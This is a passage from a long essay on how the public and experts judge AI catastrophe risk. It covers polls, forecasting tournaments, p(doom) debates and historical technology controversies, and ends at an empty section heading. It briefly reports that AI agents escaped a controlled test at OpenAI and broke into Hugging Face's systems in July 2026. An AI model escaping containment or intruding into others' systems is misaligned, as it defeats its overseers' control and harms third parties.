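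*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35% of 763 already hesitant people said that what scientists and politicians told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% said that important information was missing. These self-reports may be unreliable, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds and critics of vaccines may like to blame officials.

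An AI company that publishes a failed safety test faces the same trade-off. It can expect some readers to think less of the product and more of the company. But the Danish and American authorities wanted to protect people from a disease, and few people thought the authorities had a stake in selling the vaccine. The AI company is selling the product it describes, so readers may wonder which failures it left out.

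### Correcting a myth

In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues randomly gave 1,759 American parents one of four official messages about the MMR vaccine, or a text on another subject. One message explained that there is no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The others described the diseases, showed pictures of sick children, or told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

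None of the messages Nyhan's team tested made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. Correcting the claim that vaccines cause autism reduced belief in it, but among the parents least favourable to vaccines, the share very likely to vaccinate fell from about 70% to 45%. These parents gave up the autism claim but remained reluctant to vaccinate, as one would expect if autism had stood in for some other worry, such as distrust of drug companies. Nyhan's team suggested that the correction prompted them to think of their other objections.

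That drop comes from a small subgroup. Nyhan and Reifler later reported a similar result for flu vaccine, but Kathryn Haglin (2017) failed to reproduce it, which fits with backfire being generally rare. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, an expert's statistics on the MMR vaccine made people more favourable to it, while a story about a child who suffered a side effect had no significant effect on almost any measure when shown on its own. The safer conclusion from Nyhan's trial is that correcting a belief often doesn't change the decision, which was also true of the 97% message.

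### When experts disagree in public

Climate scientists often worry that people will lose faith in science if they see scientists argue. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, asked 3,367 people about this, including 457 climate scientists, 99 astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, 697 students in Dublin and 1,914 graduates of a university in New York state. The astrophysicists considered disagreement in their own field, and everyone else considered disagreement in climate science.

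In a survey, climate scientists tended to agree that publicising disagreement reduces public trust (4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7), as did students (4.8). Graduates (4.1) and astrophysicists (3.6) were close to neutral. The survey measured opinions about how disagreement affects trust, but did not test the effect itself. The non-experts' own trust was high, at about 2.5 for climate experts and 2.7 for other scientists on a scale from 0 to 3, although they thought climate science was more divided than climate scientists did.

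The groups differed more over why experts disagree. On a scale from 0 to 4, the students and graduates rated political ideology as a cause of disagreement at 3.1 and 3.3, and money at 3.2. Climate scientists rated these causes at 2.5 and 2.1. Astrophysicists rated them at 0.9 and 1.2 for their own field, and attributed disagreement more to complex problems and scarce data. Outsiders suspect experts of having proxy concerns more than experts suspect one another. The outsiders could be right, since strangers notice a field's biases more easily than its members do. But newspaper readers who have never seen how scientists argue over poor data have few other ways to explain the disagreement.

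Astrophysicists were also more willing to lose confidence in their own opinion when an equally informed colleague disagreed (4.5 on the seven-point scale, against 3.6 for climate scientists). The question of AI catastrophe lacks data, as cosmic ray research does, and involves money and politics, as climate change does. So if an AI researcher says in public that colleagues who disagree with her may be right, some listeners will probably see her as a careful scientist, while others will see the whole field as a dispute between competing interests.

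### How Americans see AI scientists

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveys a panel of randomly selected US adults about their views of scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used the center's surveys to compare views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and scientists in general. People rated each group on thirteen items from 1 to 5. The table shows six of these items, scored so that higher numbers are more favourable.

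| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit to me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as other scientists, but they have much more doubt about AI scientists' trustworthiness and values. The gap between the two groups' ratings is 0.59 for trustworthiness, 0.26 for competence and 0.15 for catching mistakes. If a general dislike of AI explained these gaps, one might expect them to be about the same size, so people seem to have a more specific concern. However, dislike could well lower some ratings more than others.

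The ratings had barely changed since 2024, even though many more Americans had started using AI. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the negative view is more than a passing panic over something new, but the two surveys were only a year apart. Political differences were smaller for AI scientists than for other scientists. On the combined five-point scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. These surveys ended in February 2025, well before the parties moved apart on how serious the risks are. They also asked about scientists, so respondents may have pictured a professor or a company's employee, and many leading AI researchers have been both.

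Trust in science in general is also associated with opinions of AI. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*) surveyed an online panel of 1,330 US adults that matched the population on age, gender, education, region and race. They expected people with more trust in science to be less concerned about AI. They report that trust in science was among the main variables associated with concern, along with experience of chatbots, gender, and preference for caution or free innovation. Their measure asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or instead replaces old problems with new ones. This is closer to optimism about progress than to a belief that scientists are honest, and Flanders and Nungsari had found that a similar question best predicted opinions of AI. The study therefore doesn't show how much opinions of AI depend on trust in scientists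 themselves. Palm and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who asked about AI scientists and companies and found that people who trusted the scientists more were more supportive of developing AI.

Neither survey shows whether dislike of AI or distrust of its makers came first. People who dislike AI may trust its makers less as a result, just as Britons who disliked GM food seem to have trusted its regulators less.

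### Warnings without a consensus

Experts don't agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, which makes it hard to write an honest consensus message about the risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could accurately report either that half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or less, or that their average estimate was about one in six, and these reports would leave readers with quite different impressions.

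Experts do agree on narrower points. A consensus message could accurately report, for example, that most experts in Field's survey thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Evidence from climate change messaging suggests that such a message would correct people's beliefs about expert opinion but have little direct effect on the policies they support.

Some warnings about AI risk come from the companies that build the systems, which could make those warnings more convincing. Psychologists have found that people are more persuaded by speakers who argue against their own interest. In an experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal persuaded readers when he argued for tougher courts but not when he argued for more lenient ones. A company that calls its own product dangerous also seems to be arguing against its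 interest, but it loses this advantage when people suspect that the warning is marketing.

There is little direct evidence on how the public receives the companies' warnings. In the Public First poll, French respondents were more inclined to think such warnings sincere than to call them marketing. Americans' lack of trust in the companies' leaders would suggest a worse result, but the countries differ, and the question was about laboratory staff, who may seem more believable than their employers. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with its wording, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. But people can agree with the statement without trusting those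 who signed it.

People who warn about AI risk may also worry that they will lose credibility if they propose a remedy. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes evidence that this usually doesn't happen. In one of these experiments, by John Kotcher and colleagues (2017), a climate scientist lost credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear plants. By analogy, an AI scientist could probably call for independent safety tests, which most Americans already want, without losing much credibility. Calling for a halt to all AI development is more like recommending nuclear plants, so it might reduce a scientist's credibility more.

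### What an hour of argument did

At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, the audience heard a case for the danger for 13 minutes, a conversation with counterarguments for about 35, and questions for another 13. The median estimate of the risk went from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Converting each band to its midpoint gives these average changes:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
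|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

After only an hour's talk, the newcomers were more alarmed and also surer of their answers. Their certainty rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Some of this may be because the speaker was fluent and the newcomers didn't yet know the best counterarguments.

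Chance could easily explain the fall among the experts. Two of them changed their estimates, and if each was equally likely to move either way, the chance that both would move down is 25%, which is the *p*-value in the paper. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People whom the talk surprised may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and that alone would make newcomers look easier to move. Soares co-wrote the paper and gave the talk it evaluates, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the survey. Even a repeat could not show whether the newcomers or the experts were closer to the truth.

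### Should experts quote a probability of doom?

Researchers and journalists often ask people for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a single number is the wrong answer. He separates uncertainty due to randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, from uncertainty due to ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the faces. He argues that far more of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance, which probability handles badly.

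Lohn imagines a die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. If someone asks you for the probability of rolling a star, you might reasonably say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so what he calls Belief is 1/6. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and what he calls Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance, and it would close if you saw the other three sides.

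An expert can express this with three numbers that add up to one: her certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), her certainty that it won't (*N*), and her ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C* and Plausibility is 1 − *N*. Both of Lohn's examples match a probability of *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*), which ignores *I*. The median of 25% in the concerned group of Rosenberg and colleagues could then stand for very different opinions:

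| Certain it happens (*C*) | Certain it doesn't (*N*) | Ignorance (*I*) | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

A minister who hears "25%" from two experts can't tell which one claims to know the odds and which has almost no evidence either way.

The method also accounts for trust. If an expert gives 20% for catastrophe and 80% against, and an analyst considers her 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3 and counts the remaining 0.7 as ignorance. Belief in catastrophe falls from 20% to 6%, while its Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%. Distrusting an expert who predicts safety therefore makes catastrophe more plausible without providing evidence for it. Many people seem to reason about AI companies in roughly this way.

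Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physical theory. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record or theory to work from, and their success on short-range questions doesn't show that they can forecast this one. People may still trust their estimates as much as an insurer's, without the same evidence to support them.

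Experts have reason to state uncertainty in numbers because people interpret verbal estimates differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed on the phrase. When an AI researcher says that catastrophe "can't be ruled out", her listeners likewise can't tell what odds she means. The experiments on unemployment and immigration figures suggest that a vague hedge will also reduce trust in her more than a range would.

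People can also use numbers to find out where they disagree. The exercise with Alice, Blake and Yael was possible only because participants had estimated the probability of both the catastrophe and the events that might change their minds. Someone who dislikes such figures still has to choose whether to release a system, and that choice shows roughly what probability they are acting on.

Lohn's alternative does not remove that difficulty. The regulator should hold a system back at any probability above 1%, but the second expert in the table puts the probability between 0.1% and 99.7%. The range makes her ignorance clear, but she still has to decide whether to hold the system back. Rules for combining such judgements also have problems when experts disagree. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the example of two doctors, one 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and the other 99% sure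 of concussion, who each give a 1% probability to a tumour. The standard rule discards every combination in which the doctors contradict each other, and so concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both thought very unlikely.

Experts who quote a figure can avoid much of the trouble by saying what event they mean, by what date, and how little evidence supports the figure. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask anyone who offers a probability how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Having to answer both questions makes it harder for experts to present a guess as a measurement, even when the guess is close to zero.

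## Did the evidence of 2025 and 2026 change minds?

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the following weeks researchers at AI companies warned publicly of extinction, and some companies paused part of their work on new systems. Because so much evidence arrived in so short a time, these years are a rough test of whether evidence changes minds. If it does, forecasters who expected slow progress should have become less sure of it, and opinion polls should have moved with the news.

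### What the forecasters of 2022 got wrong

In the 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies involved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions settled by September 2025. Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

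| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now be about 79% confident that the experts had it. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would count the same surprise several times, because the rapid improvement of language models led to all four.

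Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One reason is that experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in green technology, where their forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 and 0.32 million. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but both groups expected their own field to move quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

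Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This gives some support to the sceptics in the later collaboration, who tended to assume that the world changes slowly. But a forecast of no change would have failed badly on the questions about AI tests, which are the closest to the dispute.

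When the institute divided participants into four groups by near-term accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Forecasting skill may still matter, because nearly all the participants were about equally accurate, which left little difference in skill for anything to correlate with. Many of the settled questions also concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons or energy, and someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen without knowing much about AI.

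The AI results are more directly relevant to the disagreement about timing. The sceptics in the collaboration also expected AI to become the main force deciding the future, but centuries later than the concerned participants did. A superforecaster who is surprised by the speed of progress has a reason to expect this, and some of the risk, sooner. The check scores forecasts that people made in 2022, so it shows who was surprised but not who then changed their minds. The institute also planned to ask a panel of experts about AI progress repeatedly, which is a better way to study revisions because researchers can compare one person's answers before and after a surprise.

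The next batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Someone who trusted both groups equally should become 90% confident in the experts if he does, but only 52% confident in the superforecasters if he doesn't, because both groups expected that he wouldn't. So if AGI arrives late, it will take a long time for the evidence to show that the sceptics were right.

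### Questions that pollsters repeated

Pew's polls, the longest series on AI, show little change in Americans' overall concern since 2023. The share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, just before the jump. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, a range close to the margin of error for a single wave. The 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do (Pew Research Center, 2026, gives the full wording). Pew then changed the wording, but the next figure was almost the same, so the change probably made little difference.

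In the polls Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it rose to 39% in 2026. People can therefore cite the series as evidence that the events of 2025 and 2026 alarmed the public by starting in 2025, or as evidence that they did not by starting in 2023.

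The biggest change appears in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), where the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell 7 points, from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good than harm fell 4 points, from 38% to 34%. This suggests that most of the rise came from people making up their minds, although different people answered each poll, and some may have moved in both directions.

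Other answers in the same two polls hint at what people had in mind. Americans' trust in the information AI gives them changed little, with 27% saying they "hardly ever" trusted it, up from 24%. The share who said AI affected their daily lives a lot stayed at 21%. More people had used AI to research a topic, 51% compared with 37% before. But the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56% to 70%, and the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%.

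These figures are consistent with the view that dislike of AI draws on concerns about work and power. But the question was about harm in daily life, which includes losing a job, so people who answered "more harm" because they worried about work were not disguising that worry as something else. Quinnipiac's trends don't show whether the same worry also makes people think AI will escape human control.

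Much of the change in opinion was among young adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in December 2022 to 55% in June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Pew's flat total therefore hides opposite shifts in the two age groups. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found that 20% of the same age group trusted companies at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier. Most young adults use chatbots, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their worry.

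Similar trends may exist elsewhere, but there is little data to show them. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that people in 34 of 37 countries tended to expect fewer jobs. Of these countries, Pew had asked the question before only in the United States.

### Before and after the breach

Pew's latest poll is from June 2026 and Gallup's is from May, so neither can show how people reacted to the summer's events. Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, after the breach and the warnings, and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, down two points from March.

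Two polls by Ipsos for the news agency Reuters were also taken after July. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of adults in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March. The 3-point rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference between two polls about 4.2 points (3 × √2). CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a more relevant result. In early October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

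| Share of Americans who ... | 2025 | 2026, before the breach | 2026, after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited (Pew) | 50% | 52% | no poll |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% | 39% | no poll |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Say AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | about 62% | no poll | 62% |

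On this evidence, opinion worsened in the year before the breach and hardly moved afterwards. Ignorance of the news can't fully explain this, because 69% of people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It is more likely that many people had already expected something like the breach. By Bayes' rule, an event changes people's views in proportion to how much it surprises them, and most voters had said a year earlier that AI could get out of control. The question also doesn't measure how likely people think disaster is, so someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 30% over the summer would have said "could" both times.

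Opinion did shift on narrower questions. The share of voters who thought the government should not let AI choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. People may change their minds more easily about a particular use of AI than about the fate of humanity, or the rise may reflect news about warfare and be unrelated to rogue agents.

Even a large change would have been hard to attribute to the breach. All Americans lived through the same summer, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. AI was also in the news because candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about jobs and data centres. In the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said so of large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%), and 56% wanted limits on building data centres. A survey already under way when the news broke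 would give better evidence, because researchers could compare people interviewed just before with similar people interviewed just after. The comparison would capture only the first reaction, but it would separate the effect of the news from the slower-building worry about work.

Comparing results from different pollsters can be misleading. In May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, according to YouGov (2026). In October, 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The drop is weak evidence that Americans became less worried after a breach and a series of warnings about extinction, because the polls used different samples. In both polls, 27% called the pace about right, but 2% of YouGov's respondents and 8% of AP-NORC's said it was too slow.

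The surveys that Roser compared in November also end only three months after the breach, with the Ipsos poll of 9–13 October. Opinion can take longer than that to settle, and the election campaign was still running during the poll.

### The parties trade places

The overall share of people in Pew's surveys who were more concerned than excited about AI also stayed flat because the parties moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives this share for each party, including independents who lean towards that party.

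| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the two parties reacted to the arrival of chatbots in much the same way. Concern then fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. The parties' nearly equal figures in 2025, 50% and 51%, reflect these trends crossing rather than agreement. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

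One mark of a proxy concern is that it follows something unrelated to the technology, such as which party holds power. Democrats' concern was 46% in both 2023 and August 2024, and it rose only after Donald Trump won the presidency that November. Trump has backed fast development of AI, so the timing fits the idea that many people base their view of AI on their view of him. But it doesn't prove this, because a Democrat can reasonably think AI is more dangerous under a government that opposes limits on it.

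That defence works less well for jobs. The share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. Pew asked about the next 20 years, and Trump will be out of office for most of them. Party feeling is therefore a plausible cause of some of the Democratic rise, though it can't be the only one. Young adults tend to lean Democratic and have become more worried about jobs, so part of the rise may reflect their job prospects rather than their politics.

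Growing concern about AI has not brought more agreement about the risk of human extinction. In the Ipsos poll of October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, as The Pulse of NH reports. But the partisan gap depends on the question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% of Americans in a September Politico poll thought it almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, with 2024 Harris and Trump voters equally likely to say so. Majorities of both parties also supported stricter regulation of AI in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, including 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

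### One summer, several readings

People with a public role in the dispute drew opposite lessons from the same months. In September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. A researcher who had just left Amodei's company, Anthropic, went further and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Amodei and the researcher both believed the danger was real and close. They disagreed about whether a company that believes this should keep building more slowly or whether its staff should refuse to take part.

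Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Asked why his government has set no limits on AI, he often replies that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. An incident like the breach counts at least a little against the first claim, but the second is about the effects of a slowdown and would stand even if the danger were real. At the end of September Trump announced that six companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including work with independent auditors, with no stated consequence for a company that ignores them. A politician who thought the danger entirely imaginary would have little reason to want even this agreement, except perhaps to head off a stricter law.

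Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly, told Reuters that competition with China is "not top of mind for most Americans, nor should it be". Polls support his claim about what Americans think. When the September Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But his view that competition with China shouldn't be top of mind is a judgement about what ought to matter. A voter who thinks Chinese control of the most powerful AI would be a disaster can accept the poll's figures and still reject that judgement.

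In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. People who suspect this can find a warning reassuring, as Omar did. The breach is harder to discount, because a company has little to gain from its agents breaking into another firm, and that firm has its own reasons to complain and its own record of what happened. A pause also costs money. Someone who dismissed the executives' statements could reasonably take these events more seriously, provided she heard about them from a source other than the companies.

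The public doubts the remedy more often than it doubts the speakers. In that poll, 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 58% wanted to pause development. Among Trump voters the figures were 60% and 44%. So at least 12% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters saw that risk but did not support a pause. Some may think a pause would fail, others may think the benefits are worth the risk, and others may feel they have no say in the decision. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving lorries to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

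## How have earlier disputes over risky technology ended?

The events of 2026 barely moved American opinion on AI, but a dispute can end without anyone changing their mind, because judges rule, parliaments vote, or people stop talking about the subject. Scholars call the end of a controversy closure. In the 1980s a group of philosophers, historians and sociologists studied how it happens, and their essays appeared in *Scientific Controversies* (1987), edited by Engelhardt and Caplan. The cases include nuclear power, workplace safety standards, and Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure from apricot kernels. In his chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp treats closure as an outcome and notes that a controversy can end without anyone having found the truth.

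### Five kinds of ending

Beder (1991), in *Controversy and Closure*, sets out the five kinds of closure that Engelhardt and Caplan distinguished:

- Sound argument ends a dispute when the parties freely agree because they accept the same facts. Geologists argued for half a century over whether continents move, until measurements of the sea floor convinced nearly all of them in the 1960s.
- Consensus ends a dispute when people come to share a view, whether or not the evidence for it is good. In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a conference on liver transplants, and its panel endorsed their wider use. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, argue that such conferences contained controversies more than they resolved them.
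- Force ends a dispute when an authority imposes a decision or cuts off the money. Beauchamp's own list has procedure here, meaning a decision under agreed rules. In 1974 American psychiatrists voted on their association's decision to stop classing homosexuality as a mental disorder, and 58% upheld it.
- Negotiation ends a dispute when the parties accept terms that none of them thinks best. The Hollywood screenwriters' contract of 2023, with its limits on AI, is an example.
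- Loss of interest, which Beauchamp calls natural death, ends a dispute when people stop caring about it, with nothing resolved.

Beder, who studied a dispute over sewage on Sydney's beaches, warns that a dispute may not have ended the way it appears to. A government may impose a decision and present it as the conclusion of a scientific study. People who seem to have lost interest may instead have given up hope of being heard.

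She also points out that a dispute can end for some people but not for others. Sydney's engineers agreed among themselves to pipe the city's sewage further out to sea without treating it better, and then persuaded the politicians. At the start of summer 1988–89 the public seemed to have accepted the plan, but on Good Friday almost a quarter of a million people went to a concert on Bondi Beach to protest against the pollution. AI companies and governments could likewise reach an agreement that settles the matter only for themselves.

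### A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, often inside a bacterium that then copies it. In 1971 a biologist proposed putting a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. A colleague objected that the hybrid might escape and cause a new disease, and the experiment did not go ahead. Molecular biologists called for a pause on the riskiest work in 1974, and in June 1976 the NIH, which funds most American medical research, issued safety rules. The rules ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained the organisms inside.

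That month a Boston weekly reported that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. He was a longtime opponent of the university and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also set up a review board of residents who had no stake in the research.

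The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a homemaker. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had done research in biology, and they worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. Over about four months they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research and laboratory technicians. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the work under rules slightly stricter than the national ones. The council voted nine to none, with Vellucci in favour, to make nearly all of their recommendations law.

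The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) sets out the conditions. Researchers in P3 laboratories had to use a weakened strain of bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Their institutions had to check whether organisms were surviving in workers' bodies, report unusual illnesses to the city, and put a member of the community on their safety committees. The council banned the most dangerous class of experiments, set up a city Biohazards Committee to inspect laboratories, and allowed the health commissioner to close any that broke the rules.

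George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both told a reporter that the board had done good work, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Meselson's only reservation was that the rule on weakened bacteria was stricter than P3 work needed. The board's chairman replied that the rule added a precaution with little trouble for the researchers.

The evidence did not prove that the research was safe. According to Cambridge Day, the existing data favoured the scientists who wanted to proceed. But Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the board, wrote in comments that appear in *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) that many of the assurances rested on assumptions, analogies and extrapolation from few data. The board chose conditions that would be a small burden if the scientists were right and would help if they were wrong. A test of workers' gut bacteria,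 for example, could detect an escape that the scientists thought nearly impossible.

The board left some objections unanswered because the council had asked it only about public health. Some opponents thought that moving genes between species violated God's law, and no monitoring could satisfy them. The board wrote in its report that questions such as whether all knowledge is worth pursuing went beyond its task and deserved a wider public discussion. Park and Thacher, who wrote for a magazine of radical scientists, complained that the board had not asked who would gain from genetic engineering.

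Vellucci's worry looks partly like a proxy concern. Time's *Doomsday* reported that he used the furore to badger Harvard, and according to *From Controversy to Cure* he later had no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it brought in taxes. But the ordinance suited the mayor whether he feared escaping microbes or wanted some power over the university, because it gave the city its own inspectors. A scientific report could have addressed only the fear of microbes.

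The rules changed as more evidence arrived after the vote. The NIH paid for experiments on the risks, and from December 1978 it revised its guidelines about every three months. *Send in the Clones* (1978) reports that Cambridge kept its stricter ordinance when the national rules relaxed, and that its committee approved Harvard's $600,000 laboratory. In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, which describes a historical study by Robin Scheffler, reports that companies accepted the regulation and the area became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The geneticist George Church, who worked on the research as a student, says the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored bioterrorism.

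Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that Cambridge made the hazards of recombinant DNA research a matter of urban public health, whereas scientists had treated them as a matter of national research policy. A city can do this when the danger comes from a building within its borders and inspectors know what to look for. It could regulate a data centre's generators this way, but it could do little about an AI model that people can use from anywhere.

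### Fourteen days for embryo research

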